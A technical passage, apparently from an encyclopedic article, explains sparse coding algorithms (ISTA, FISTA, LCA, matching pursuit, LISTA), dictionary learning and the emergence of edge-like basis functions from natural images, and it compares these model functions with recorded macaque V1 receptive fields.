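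yₖ₊₁ = aₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(aₖ − aₖ₋₁), with t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2.

The factor multiplying the latest move starts at 0, continues with 0.28, 0.43 and 0.53, and approaches 1. The algorithm therefore builds up momentum, with almost no extra computation per iteration. The upper bound on the gap becomes 2L‖a₀ − a*‖²/(k + 1)², so ten times as many iterations shrink the bound about a hundredfold.

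For the two-function example, the bounds guarantee a gap below 0.001 after 648 iterations of ISTA or 50 of FISTA. Because the bounds cover the worst case, the actual counts are much lower, at 7 for ISTA and 5 for FISTA. FISTA sets the second coefficient to zero at the fifth iteration, while ISTA does so at the eighth. FISTA's first coefficient then overshoots to 0.918 before returning. The energy can rise briefly with FISTA but never with ISTA.

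The advantage is larger on hard problems. When Beck and Teboulle sharpened a blurred 256 × 256-pixel photograph, FISTA reached a lower energy in 100 iterations than ISTA did in 1,000. In a noise-free test without a penalty, FISTA matched ISTA's 10,000-iteration result in 275 iterations.

These guarantees concern the energy, but different codes can have nearly equal energies. Daubechies and colleagues proved that the codes produced by ISTA converge to a minimiser. For FISTA with its original choice of t, this was not proved until October 2025. Jang and Ryu found the proof with the help of AI, and Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen found it independently. Bauschke and Moursi (2026) give a self-contained version in *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence*. Salzo (2025) extended the result to noisy and approximate updates in *The iterates of FISTA converge even under inexact computations and stochastic gradients*.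 When several codes have the same minimum energy, the one reached can depend on the algorithm. In a two-dimensional example from Bauschke and Moursi, FISTA ends near (0.483, 0.517), while the unaccelerated method ends at (1, 0) from the same start.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed a different route to the same minimum in 2008, the locally competitive algorithm or LCA. It runs in continuous time, like the 1996 rule, but gives each unit two quantities. The internal state u resembles a neuron's membrane voltage, and the output a is the coefficient. They obey

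τ du/dt = Φᵀx − u − (ΦᵀΦ − I)a, with a = T(u).

The constant τ sets the time scale, and T is again the soft threshold, now with a threshold of λ. The identity matrix I removes each unit's overlap with itself, so units inhibit only one another. The term −u is a leak that returns the state to zero when there is no input.

In the LCA, a unit influences its neighbours only when its internal state exceeds the threshold λ, whereas under the 1996 rule any unit with a non-zero coefficient does, however small the coefficient. In the example, both states start at zero and rise with their drives. The first unit crosses the threshold first and begins to inhibit the second, whose output still peaks at about 0.17 before falling back to zero after about five time constants. The states settle at u = (1, 0.06) and the outputs at (0.9, 0), the same code that ISTA approaches.

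That agreement follows from the equation for u, which reduces to u − a = Φᵀ(x − Φa) when u stops changing. For an active unit, the soft threshold makes the left side λ if the unit's activity is positive and −λ if it is negative. For a silent unit, the left side is between −λ and λ. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of E with an L1 penalty. Other threshold functions correspond to other penalties.

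*Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* proves that the LCA converges to the best code whenever that code is unique. Under mild conditions, the LCA identifies the set of active units in finite time, and under stricter ones it approaches the solution exponentially fast. It also suits hardware, and perhaps brains, because each unit needs only its own drive and the outputs of units that overlap with it.

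### Matching pursuit

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced a greedy alternative, matching pursuit, in 1993. It builds up a code one basis function at a time:

1. Set the residual equal to the image and all coefficients to zero.
2. Find the basis function whose overlap with the residual is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that overlap to its coefficient, and subtract the corresponding multiple of the basis function from the residual.
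4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough or the code has as many active units as allowed.

In the two-function example, matching pursuit picks φ₁, gives it a coefficient of 1 and finishes after one round. The coefficient does not shrink because the method has no penalty. Matching pursuit limits L0 directly and does not minimise E.

Greedy selection can choose the wrong function when one function partly resembles several others. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the image is the sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0). The overlaps are 1, 1 and 1.2, so matching pursuit starts with the third function, which is not part of the image. If it stops after two rounds, the code is (0.28, 0, 1.2). Further rounds gradually correct the mistake. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen coefficients at every round and reaches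 the code (1, 1, 0) on the third.

Minimising the energy gives a better code here, though not a perfect one. With λ = 0.1, the best code is about (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), so the misleading function still gets a small coefficient. That coefficient shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero.

### When the true code can be recovered

If a sparse code generated the input, as assumed in the probabilistic reading, the search for the lowest-energy code can be relied on to recover it only if the input has no other equally sparse code.

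Whether an input has a single sparsest code depends on the dictionary. With the earlier two-pixel dictionary, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the image (2, 1) has three codes with two active functions each: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2). Counting active functions can't single out one of them, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

In general, suppose that two codes with at most k active units each give the same image. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and reconstructs to nothing at all. Codes with k active units are therefore unique if no combination of 2k or fewer basis functions cancels out. The restricted isometry property is a more robust version of this condition. A dictionary has the property of order s, with constant δ, if

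(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Φa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code a with at most s non-zero entries. In plain words, every small group of basis functions is close to perpendicular, so different sparse codes produce clearly different images. The pair with overlap 0.6 has δ = 0.6 at order 2, because the reconstruction's squared length lies between 0.4 and 1.6 times that of the code.

Any δ below 1 at order 2k guarantees that the sparse code is unique, but finding it without trying every combination requires a stricter condition. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that if δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, the sparse code has the smallest L1 of all codes that reconstruct the input exactly. The pair in the example fails this test, yet minimizing L1 still selects the right function, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem applies to exact reconstruction, so a positive λ still causes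 shrinkage.

Dictionaries with random entries satisfy the property with high probability if the number of input dimensions is at least some constant times k ln(n/k), where n is the number of basis functions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply this to the internal activations of language models. With a million possible concepts (n) and 100 active at once (k), the formula gives about 920 dimensions if the constant is 1. They estimate that a linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000, which is enough for nonlinear inference but far too few for a linear readout. In controlled experiments where they supplied the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tested, even for combinations of active units absent from the training data.

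Many basis functions learned from natural images are very similar to one another, which the property rules out, and checking every small subset of a large dictionary is impractical. For such learned dictionaries, the theorems explain why sparse inference can work, but they rarely guarantee that a particular code is right.

### Training a network to imitate the search

Even FISTA may need dozens or hundreds of iterations per input, which is too slow for some applications. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that FISTA is a generic method that uses neither the structure of the particular problem nor the distribution of the inputs. A program that encodes millions of similar images could use what it learned from the earlier ones.

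Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, did this by turning ISTA into a neural network. One iteration of ISTA can be written as

aₖ₊₁ = T(W₁x + W₂aₖ), with W₁ = ηΦᵀ and W₂ = I − ηΦᵀΦ.

This update has the form of a network layer, with two matrix multiplications followed by a simple nonlinearity. Units compete through the matrix W₂, whose off-diagonal entries are −0.375 in the two-function example, so each unit suppresses the other. Stacking a fixed number of these layers gives a network that performs one iteration of ISTA per layer. Learned ISTA (LISTA) trains W₁, W₂ and the thresholds so that the output after a few layers matches known sparse codes for a set of training inputs.

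Better weights can save many iterations. In the example, a single layer with W₁ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ turns the input into (1, 0) before thresholding and (0.9, 0) after it, which is the exact minimum. This works because the two basis functions are linearly independent. An overcomplete dictionary has no such inverse, so one layer is generally not enough. LeCun's group at NYU had earlier reported that trained encoders with one linear transform and a nonlinearity generally failed to predict sparse codes. Applying W₂ repeatedly allows what Gregor and LeCun call approximate explaining away. A second version of their network, modelled on an algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time, reached the same approximation error as that algorithm with a tenth of the computation.

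Later theory partly explains the gain. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) shows that some weights make the error shrink by a constant factor per layer, whereas ISTA's general guarantee is much weaker. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) adds that the network can work for all sparse codes only if its weights meet certain conditions. Neither result guarantees that training will find such weights.

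*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) proposes a more restricted variant that keeps ISTA's matrices and learns only one step size per layer. A 20-layer network with 10 input dimensions and 20 basis functions then has 20 learned parameters, compared with about 12,000 if every layer has its own matrices. The two-function example suggests why learning step sizes can help. ISTA's step of 0.625 is safe for any code, but once only φ₁ is active, a step of 1 lands exactly on 0.9.

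Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls methods of this kind amortised because they spread the computation needed to solve one problem over many similar ones. He classes LISTA as semi-amortised because its layers follow the steps of a solver. The encoder of a typical sparse autoencoder computes the code in a single pass, without following those steps.

According to *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), LISTA is more efficient than the iterative algorithms but does not necessarily find a more accurate code. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) notes that a trained network no longer explicitly solves the original minimisation problem. ISTA can run for longer if its answer is not yet good enough, while a trained network stops after its last layer. ISTA also treats an unusual image like any other, whereas the network's weights are fitted to the images it was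 trained on. Gregor and LeCun suggested combining the network's speed with the accuracy of an exact algorithm by using the network's output as the algorithm's starting point.

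## How does minimising the energy produce edge-like basis functions?

Inference requires an existing dictionary, Φ. To learn one, Olshausen and Field minimised the same energy over Φ as well, averaged over many images. Their algorithm alternates between an inner loop, which finds the code for each image with the dictionary fixed, and an outer loop, which changes the dictionary slightly with those codes fixed. Nothing in either loop specifies edges, orientation or position.

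### The learning rule

The rule for the outer loop follows from E. Suppose that basis function φᵢ changes by a small amount δ. The reconstruction then changes by aᵢδ, and the error term by about −aᵢ(x − Φa)·δ. The error falls fastest when δ points along aᵢ(x − Φa), which is the residual multiplied by the coefficient. The penalty doesn't contain Φ, so it adds nothing. Averaging over a batch of images gives

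Δφᵢ = η⟨aᵢ(x − Φa)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the average and η is now the learning rate.

This derivation ignores the fact that changing the dictionary also shifts the best codes. This is harmless if inference has reached a minimum, because a small shift in the code then barely changes the energy.

Each basis function therefore moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed in the images where its coefficient was not zero. Images where its coefficient was zero do not change it. Olshausen and Field described this as Hebbian learning on the residual. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends.

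For example, suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), the image is (0.8, 0.6), and the energy uses the L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. The overlap is 0.8, so the best coefficient is 0.7 and the residual is (0.1, 0.6). With η = 0.5, the update adds 0.35 × (0.1, 0.6), so the basis function becomes (1.035, 0.21), about 11 degrees closer to the image. After rescaling to length 1, it lowers the minimum energy for this image from 0.255 to 0.177. Training on this image alone would eventually turn the function into a copy of the image. With many images, the function settles where their updates balance.

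### Why the lengths need a limit

In the example the basis function also grew longer, and without a constraint it would keep growing. Doubling the length of a basis function and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the code sparser. The other two penalties from 1996 can be reduced in the same way, since they too fall as coefficients shrink.

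The learning rule leads directly to the loophole. At a minimum of E with an L1 penalty, each active function's overlap with the residual has size λ and the same sign as its coefficient, so their product is always positive. Each update to a function of length 1 therefore includes a lengthening of ηλ⟨|aᵢ|⟩, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035.

Olshausen and colleagues trace the loophole to the approximation noted earlier, in which E uses only the best code for each image. The determinant term closes the loophole in independent component analysis.

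The remedy in 1996 was to adjust the length of each basis function during training so that all coefficients kept the same variance. If a coefficient becomes too small on average, the algorithm shortens its basis function, and the coefficient has to grow to compensate. Later work mostly constrains the lengths directly. Rentzeperis and colleagues reset every basis function to length 1 at each learning step, while *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) allows any length up to 1. The two constraints usually have the same effect, because a longer function always allows smaller coefficients, which lower the sparseness penalty.

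Even with the lengths fixed, more than one dictionary is optimal, because reordering the basis functions, or reversing the sign of one along with its coefficients, leaves the energy unchanged. A dictionary of 192 functions has 2¹⁹² equivalent versions from sign changes alone. Since E is not convex in the code and dictionary together, training may also stop at a local minimum.

### Faster algorithms

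Gradient steps on the dictionary are slow and don't use all the available information. Once the codes are fixed, finding the best dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem, which can be solved directly.

K-SVD, which Michal Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, updates one basis function at a time. It takes the images whose codes use that function and subtracts the contributions of all the other functions. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the single pattern and coefficients that best fit what remains. K-SVD usually limits L0 instead of applying a penalty.

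Online dictionary learning, developed by Julien Mairal and colleagues, processes images in small batches. It keeps running totals of the products of coefficients with one another and with the pixels. These totals let each dictionary update take all the earlier codes into account without storing them. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* uses this method on natural images and reports that K-SVD and other approaches give similar results.

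### Tests on images with known components

Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested whether the algorithm could find sparse structure that they had planted in three sets of artificial images. In the first set, each pixel took an independent random value from a sharply peaked, heavy-tailed distribution, so most pixels were close to zero. The second set used gratings in place of pixels, so a few gratings dominated each image. Each image in the third set combined a small number of overlapping, non-orthogonal Gabor functions.

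The algorithm started from random basis functions each time and recovered single pixels from the first set, gratings from the second and Gabor functions from the third. The published test used the penalty −exp(−x²), and the other penalties gave the same results.

These tests are evidence against a built-in bias towards edges, since an algorithm with that bias would have found edges in the sparse pixels too. They do not show that the algorithm always recovers the true components, because the planted structure matched the model's assumptions exactly.

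### The experiment on natural scenes

The main experiment used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first passed them through a filter that multiplies the amplitude at spatial frequency f by

R(f) = f exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture.

The factor f whitens the images by cancelling the 1/f fall in their amplitude. The remaining exponential factor is close to 1 at low frequencies but falls to 0.37 at 200 cycles per picture and 0.07 at 256, the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent along a row or column. This cut-off removes artefacts of the square grid, which can represent finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows.

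They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16-pixel patches. A patch has 256 pixels, but the cut-off leaves little signal power in many of those dimensions, so the number of meaningful dimensions is closer to 192 than you would expect from the pixel count. The penalty on each coefficient was log(1 + x²), where x is the coefficient divided by σ, the standard deviation of the images. They set λ/σ to 0.14 under their scaling of the energy function.

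The basis functions started as random patterns. For each patch, a conjugate gradient method, a faster variant of plain gradient descent, adjusted the code until the energy changed by less than 1%. The basis functions were updated once every 100 patches and became stable after about 4,000 updates, or about 400,000 patches.

By then, the great majority of the basis functions were localised and oriented. The exceptions were the lowest-frequency functions, which spread over more of the patch. Together the functions covered the different positions, orientations and spatial frequencies, much as in a wavelet code. A smaller version of the experiment, with 144 functions on 12 × 12 patches, gave similar results.

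| Measure | Learned functions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial-frequency bandwidth | 1.1 octaves on average | about 1.5 octaves in simple cells |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 on average | about 2 in simple cells |
| Entropy of the coefficients | 4.0 bits | 4.6 bits before training |
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 20 | 7 before training |

The learned functions were therefore somewhat stubbier than typical simple-cell receptive fields and more narrowly tuned to spatial frequency. Both averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the functions varied considerably. The mean-square reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

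The comparison with random functions in the last two rows is necessary because the penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero whatever the dictionary. Even the random dictionary reached a kurtosis of 7, on a scale where a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of zero, so a peaked histogram alone is poor evidence that a dictionary suits its images. Learning raised the kurtosis to 20 with the same penalty strength.

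A basis function differs slightly from a receptive field because a unit's response also depends on the penalty and on competition from other units. Olshausen and Field measured receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting single spots at every position and recording how each coefficient responded. The maps closely resembled the basis functions but covered a slightly smaller area. The researchers attributed the smaller area to the penalty, which makes each unit more selective.

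### Why edges lower the energy

The penalty is low when a few basis functions can account for a patch. One example is a 16 × 16 patch containing a thin vertical line that runs its full height, with a value of 0.25 in each of the line's 16 pixels and zero elsewhere, so that the squared entries sum to 1. Three dictionaries can reproduce this patch exactly, but with different L1 penalties. A dictionary of single pixels uses 16 coefficients of 0.25, for a penalty of 4. A dictionary of sinusoids needs up to 16 coefficients, for a penalty of 3 to 4 depending on where the line is. A dictionary that contains the line itself needs only one coefficient, for a penalty of 1.

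If the number of functions were unlimited, the dictionary with the lowest energy would contain every patch in the training set. But 192 functions have to represent hundreds of thousands of patches, so a function lowers the average energy only if the structure it matches recurs often. Short stretches of edge recur throughout natural scenes, and most of the functions that match them can stay inactive for any given patch.

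The shape of real contours limits how long and narrowly tuned these functions can usefully be. A perfectly straight edge is a sum of sinusoids whose phases align along its whole length. Natural contours curve irregularly at many scales, so their components align only over short distances. Olshausen and Field cite earlier work by Field in which filters with bandwidths of about one to two octaves best captured this partial alignment.

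The learning rule plausibly explains how random patterns come to specialise. Suppose one pattern happens to resemble a vertical edge slightly more than the others do. It receives a larger coefficient for patches with such an edge, so it learns more from them and comes to resemble the edge more closely. It also accounts for the edge in the reconstruction, which lowers the coefficients of overlapping functions for those patches, so these functions learn mainly from other patches. Olshausen and Field described the process as a search for functions whose coefficients can "tolerate 'sparsification'" with the least reconstruction error. They considered edge-like functions an unsurprising result, because they reflect the localised, oriented structures in natural images.

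### Adding more basis functions

Olshausen and Field gave a fuller account of the model in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). They proposed that the nonlinear responses of an overcomplete code could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells. The model also predicts how units with overlapping basis functions should interact when an animal views natural scenes.

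A larger dictionary can also change the functions. Olshausen and colleagues trained a wavelet version of the model on the same ten photographs. It learned a few small patterns and repeated each at every scale and at regularly spaced positions. Three patterns per scale gave as many coefficients as pixels. Adding a fourth pattern narrowed the orientation tuning, but using six did not narrow it further.

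Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found new types of basis function, different from the classic Gabor shape, as the number of functions approached ten times the number of dimensions. The familiar set of Gabor functions is therefore partly a result of using a small dictionary. The larger dictionaries represented images with a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but improved image denoising only modestly.

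### Edge filters from independent component analysis

If edges are a property of natural images and not of one particular energy function, related methods should find them too. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) tested this with independent component analysis in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. They took 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of scenes with trees and leaves, and learned 144 filters whose outputs were as independent as their algorithm could make them. Most of the filters were localised and oriented.

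They compared these filters with two other sets that also produce uncorrelated outputs. Principal components extend across the whole patch, while each symmetrical whitening filter responds to a single pixel minus its surroundings. The independent components are intermediate in spatial extent. Their outputs had a mean kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for the principal components and 4.5 for the whitening filters. These values are not comparable with the kurtosis of 20 from 1996, because no penalty pushed these outputs towards zero.

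The corresponding basis functions looked less like those of Olshausen and Field, resembling edges that ran across the patch with no clear localisation. But when Bell and Sejnowski applied their algorithm to Olshausen's filtered images, they obtained localised Gabor-like functions at several scales. Part of the original difference was therefore due to how the images were prepared.

Their algorithm assumes that the components have sparse distributions, so it is not a fully independent test. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, used a method that makes no such assumption. It looks for filters whose output has either extremely high or extremely low kurtosis. Across 4,212 photographs, they found only maxima. This is better evidence that natural images are sparse, because the method could also have found minima.

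A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels, taken from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs. Again the filters resembled simple-cell receptive fields, and most of their properties had distributions close to those of macaque cells. But photographs of a waterside landscape with grass and reeds gave noticeably different filters from photographs taken inside a wood, including in how narrowly they were tuned to orientation. Averages from ten photographs of one region, such as the 1.1 octaves found in 1996, might therefore shift somewhat with different photographs.

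### What depends on the preprocessing

Preprocessing affects sparse coding more fundamentally than it affects independent component analysis (ICA). ICA has no error term, so if the input is whitened with an invertible filter, its own filters can adjust to compensate and produce the same outputs. Bell and Sejnowski also trained on unwhitened images and got similar filters, but training was much slower. In sparse coding, whitening changes how much different errors count, so it changes the minimum of the energy.

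*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows edge-like functions emerging when 256 basis functions are learned from 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels with an L1 penalty. After subtracting only the mean brightness of each patch, the dictionary contained both broad, low-frequency patterns and localised, oriented, Gabor-like ones. After whitening, it contained only Gabor-like ones. With colour patches and no whitening, about 230 of the 256 functions were almost grey. The rest paired opposing colours, such as blue with yellow, as some neurons in the visual system do.

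Besides the argument based on the squared error, the usual reason for whitening is that it makes learning easier. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) lists among the benefits of whitening faster, more stable optimisation and less bias towards the directions in which the data vary most. It adds that few researchers whiten the data when they train modern sparse autoencoders.

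A drawback of whitening is that it amplifies the finest detail, where the pixel grid leaves traces. Bell and Sejnowski's filters included small checkerboards. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found that about 30% of their filters had no orientation and covered only a few pixels. They treated these filters as artefacts and left them out of their analysis. When they discarded the weakest quarter of the principal components before training, all the filters were oriented. The cut-off in Olshausen and Field's filter served a similar purpose.

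The size of the learned functions also depends on such choices. In both ICA experiments, most filters were about as fine as the pixel grid allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf then reduced the patches from 324 dimensions to 240, 160, 80 and 40, which changed the scale of the filters but not the relative distribution of their other properties. The spatial scale of a learned dictionary is therefore weak evidence about the brain unless the preprocessing matches what the eye does.

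The grid may also affect orientation. Rentzeperis and colleagues found that more of their basis functions preferred vertical than any other orientation, and compared this with the brain's bias towards vertical and horizontal. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had earlier found an excess of horizontal and vertical filters, but much of it remained after they rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any real bias in the scenes. They concluded that the sampling grid was largely responsible. Some of the vertical preference that Rentzeperis and colleagues found could have the same cause, although a square grid should favour horizontal functions equally.

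### What depends on the penalty

The choice of penalty matters less for the general result. The three penalties tried in 1996 gave similar functions. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared four penalties, using about 500 functions for 16 × 16 patches and adjusting each method to the same reconstruction error. All four also produced localised, oriented functions. The method with the sparsest codes, which used a continuous penalty designed to have the same best codes as L0, produced circular functions as well, which were generally absent from the others.

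This difference seems to come from how sparse the codes are, not from the formula for the penalty. When Rentzeperis and colleagues increased λ for the L1 method until its codes were about as sparse, it also produced circular functions, but its error was roughly three times as high.

They also encoded images under each penalty with the dictionaries learned under the others, and reconstruction error and activity barely changed. Dictionaries that look quite different can therefore encode images almost equally well, so a low energy is only weak evidence for the exact shape of any basis function.

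### Other objectives that produce edge filters

K-means clustering, an even simpler method, can also find Gabor-like patterns. It divides the patches into groups and represents each patch by the average of its group. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, K-means with 256 groups produced mostly low-frequency patterns from unwhitened patches. On whitened patches, it produced Gabor-like patterns of various orientations and positions, and some checkerboards.

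This result is largely consistent with sparse coding, because K-means is itself an extremely sparse code in which exactly one coefficient equals 1 and the rest are zero. It suggests that even a very crude balance between error and penalty can produce edges, provided that the images are whitened.

Methods less closely related to sparse coding can produce similar receptive fields. Rao and Ballard, in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields* (1998), trained a network to separate what an image contains from how far its contents have shifted. The network also learned localised, oriented receptive fields, and they offered this result as an alternative account of what such neurons are for. Bell and Sejnowski describe studies by Law and Cooper and by Shouval that obtained oriented and somewhat localised fields from the BCM rule. Under this rule, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro,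 active connections strengthen when a neuron's response exceeds a sliding threshold and weaken when it falls below it.

These methods have different stated aims, but most respond to structure beyond pairwise correlations, and edges make up much of that structure in natural images. Olshausen and Field acknowledged in 1996 that several related algorithms seemed able to produce results like theirs, and that an objective based on statistical independence might too.

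The resemblance to simple cells is therefore much stronger evidence that V1 has adapted to the higher-order structure of natural scenes than it is for any particular energy function. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* likewise calls the emergence of Gabor-like patterns intriguing, but not strong evidence that the model matches real biological processes. Predictions that differ between the objectives would be more informative, such as the 1997 prediction about how units with overlapping basis functions interact.

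## How well does the model predict recorded neurons?

A model of V1 should predict more than the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields. The energy function also predicts how units respond when several parts of a stimulus interact, and how many neurons are active at once. These predictions can fail separately, because neurons could have the receptive fields the model learns without computing a sparse code, or could be sparsely active with quite different receptive fields.

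### The shapes of receptive fields

The average bandwidth and length that Olshausen and Field reported in 1996 were not far from those of real cells, but averages hide variety. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared whole distributions of shapes. He showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid random sequence of gratings and worked out from each neuron's impulses which gratings drove it. After discarding 37 of 107 measurements, mainly because the eyes might have moved, he had 70 receptive fields. He fitted each one with a Gabor function,

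h(u, v) = A exp(−u²/2σᵤ² − v²/2σᵥ²) cos(2πfu + θ),

where u runs across the light and dark strips, v runs along them, f is the spatial frequency and θ is the phase. The products σᵤf and σᵥf give the width and length of the envelope in cycles of the grating. They stay the same if the field moves, rotates or grows, so they describe its shape alone. Most of the envelope lies within two σ of the centre, so a width of 0.25 leaves room for about one cycle, or one light strip and one dark one. A width of 0.5 leaves room for about two of each. Fields for which both numbers are close to zero are round blobs.

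The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve that ran from blobs to elongated fields with several strips. Ringach placed two sets of model fields on the same plot. Nearly all the filters van Hateren and van der Schaaf learned with independent component analysis clustered around one point, so they were nearly copies of one shape at different sizes and angles. Olshausen's sparse coding fields were more scattered, but the vast majority had more strips than the recorded ones. Neither set contained many blobs, which are common in macaque V1. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had reported a good match to macaque cells, but they had compared only one-dimensional profiles.

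The mismatch does not come from confusing basis functions with receptive fields, because the sparse coding fields came from a simulated mapping experiment. Ringach also derived an approximation to such maps. If the penalty is smooth and the stimuli are weak and centred on zero, the units respond almost linearly, and their receptive fields are the rows of

(ΦᵀΦ + βI)⁻¹Φᵀ,

where β is a positive constant that depends on λ and on the curvature of the penalty at zero. With β = 0.1, the fields from this formula had a correlation of 0.89 with the simulated maps. For two basis functions with an overlap of 0.6, the same β gives the first unit a receptive field of about 1.29φ₁ − 0.71φ₂. Each unit's field therefore subtracts part of what its neighbours represent.

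Ringach left open whether sparse coding was wrong, because the predicted shapes depend on the training images, the preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these thoroughly. He also suggested that squared error might be the wrong measure of a good representation.

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the problem to the penalty instead. The 1996 penalties limit the amount of activity but let many units be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer replaced them with L0, the count of active units. A basis function of length 1 with coefficient a can lower the error term by at most a²/2, while activating it adds λ to the penalty. A unit therefore stays inactive unless its coefficient would exceed √(2λ), which is about 0.79 at the setting they used. Since an L0 penalty makes exact minimisation impractical, they designed a network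 that approximates the minimum.

Rehn and Sommer trained their network and a version of Olshausen and Field's original model on whitened 16 × 16 patches, with three times as many units as input dimensions. They compared both with 146 macaque receptive fields supplied by Ringach. The original model again produced mainly edge detectors. The new network produced blobs, edges and fields with many strips, in proportions close to those in the monkey, although it divided symmetric from antisymmetric fields too sharply. Rehn and Sommer attribute this variety to the small number of units that represent each image, because each unit then learns from a small set of closely matched images.

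Deleting weak coefficients from the original model's codes gave worse reconstructions than the new network did with the same number of active units, even after the remaining coefficients were refitted.

Rehn and Sommer tried values of λ of different orders of magnitude and kept the one that best matched the monkey data, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning. However, they tuned the original model the same way and it still failed to match. Rentzeperis and colleagues also produced blobs by raising λ with an L1 penalty, and Bornschein and colleagues did so by modelling occlusion. The missing shapes are therefore evidence against the particular models of the 1990s more than against sparse coding in general, and recovering them is weak evidence that the cortex limits the number of active neurons.

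Fitting a Gabor function to a field with some other shape gives meaningless parameters. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, compared the fields directly as images. For each of 250 macaque fields, also from Ringach's laboratory, they searched for the model field that matched it best after shifting, rotating and resizing. To find out how good a match could be, they repeated the search with the other 249 macaque fields in place of the model's. The fields from their sparse coding network matched almost as well as the real ones, though the difference was statistically significant.

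This test is lenient because it checks only that every recorded shape has a counterpart in the model. It does not penalise a model for producing shapes that monkeys lack or for getting the proportions wrong, as with the surplus of strips that Ringach found.

### Using a learned dictionary to describe neurons

A dictionary can also help describe what neurons respond to. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, using recordings from two awake macaques. The monkeys had viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses, while calcium imaging recorded the activity of many V1 neurons at once.

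For each of 781 neurons in one monkey and 632 in the other, they trained a small neural network to predict the neuron's responses. In the main version, the network's first layer contained 24 fixed filters, and only the later stages adapted to the neuron. The filters came either from sparse coding of natural images or from a standard set of Gabor functions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained networks that learned their own filters from the neuron's responses. The mean correlations between predicted and actual responses in the first monkey were as follows:

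| First-layer filters | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gabor functions | 0.377 |
| Gabor functions and three centre-surround filters | 0.395 |
| Four filters learned from the neuron's responses | 0.414 |
| Nine filters learned from the neuron's responses | 0.448 |
| Filters from sparse coding | 0.453 |

The small difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, but the network with nine learned filters had about twice as many parameters to fit. It also needed more data, since halving the training set reduced its performance by 8.1%, compared with 3.3% for the network with sparse coding filters.

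Sparse coding filters improved most on Gabor functions for neurons that the same group had earlier classed as preferring complex patterns, such as corners, to plain bars and edges. In the first monkey, they raised the correlation from 0.319 to 0.408 for these neurons, but only from 0.389 to 0.424 for neurons that responded well to simple oriented patterns.

These results depend on the stimuli, because the test patterns closely resemble some of the learned filters. When Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with natural images in one monkey, they could no longer distinguish the two classes of neuron. They accept that their findings alone are not evidence that V1 neurons have complex preferences. Filters from a network trained to classify images also outperformed Gabor functions, though by less. The fitted networks apply their filters in a single forward pass, without competition between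 units. The study therefore supports the learned dictionary as a description of V1, but does not test whether V1 minimises the energy.

### Responses to more complicated stimuli

Competition between units is easier to detect when a stimulus extends beyond a neuron's receptive field or combines two patterns. With such stimuli, physiologists have found many effects that a linear filter followed by a threshold cannot explain. Zhu and Rozell repeated the classic experiments using the locally competitive algorithm in place of real neurons. They learned a fourfold overcomplete dictionary from natural scenes, picked 72 units with well-localised receptive fields, and kept λ and the time constant the same throughout. Because firing rates cannot be negative, they allowed no negative coefficients and gave each basis function a partner of opposite sign.

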